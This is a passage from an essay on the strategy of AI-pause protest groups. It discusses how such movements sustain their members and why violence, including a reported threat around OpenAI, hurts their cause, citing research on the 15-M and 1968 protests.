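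Protest movements also have trouble sustaining their members' energy. In January 2023 Extinction Rebellion said it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and concentrate on attendance, and its next big event in London was a legal gathering. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end direct action, three years after it began. It said it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences because the new Labour government had adopted that policy, but by then many of its most committed members had been in prison. A group that expects AI to become uncontrollable within a few years may find it easier to keep members active for that long, or they may burn out faster because every month feels like the last chance.

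### Threats and violence

The break-even table does not include violence, because violence is wrong and would raise a company's costs without making a concession more likely. Anthropic spent $4.1 million on protecting its top two executives in 2025, and even several times that amount would not change a decision worth billions. Managers who fear an attack also have a strong reason not to be seen giving in.

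The reported threat that led to OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 gave staff a new reason to avoid protesters, and Stop AI and PauseAI US both had to condemn it.

Research on other movements suggests that the public also reacts badly to violence. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019), in *‘If a fight starts, watch the crowd’*, studied Spain's 15-M movement against austerity. A riot broke out in Barcelona during a survey, so the researchers could compare responses from just before and just after it. Support for the movement was about 12 percentage points lower after the riot, and the drop was smallest among core supporters.

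In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the US in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election. Nonviolent protests earlier in the decade had moved white voters towards the Democrats. The riots of 1968 were far larger than anything connected with AI, so violent protest over AI may not have an effect of the same size.

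A small group has little protection against this risk, because anyone can act in its name. PauseAI US can refuse signs that hint at violence, but it has no control over a stranger who has only read its website. If such a person attacked an AI company, the group's lawful members would have to answer for it to reporters, legislators, and the staff they hope to persuade.
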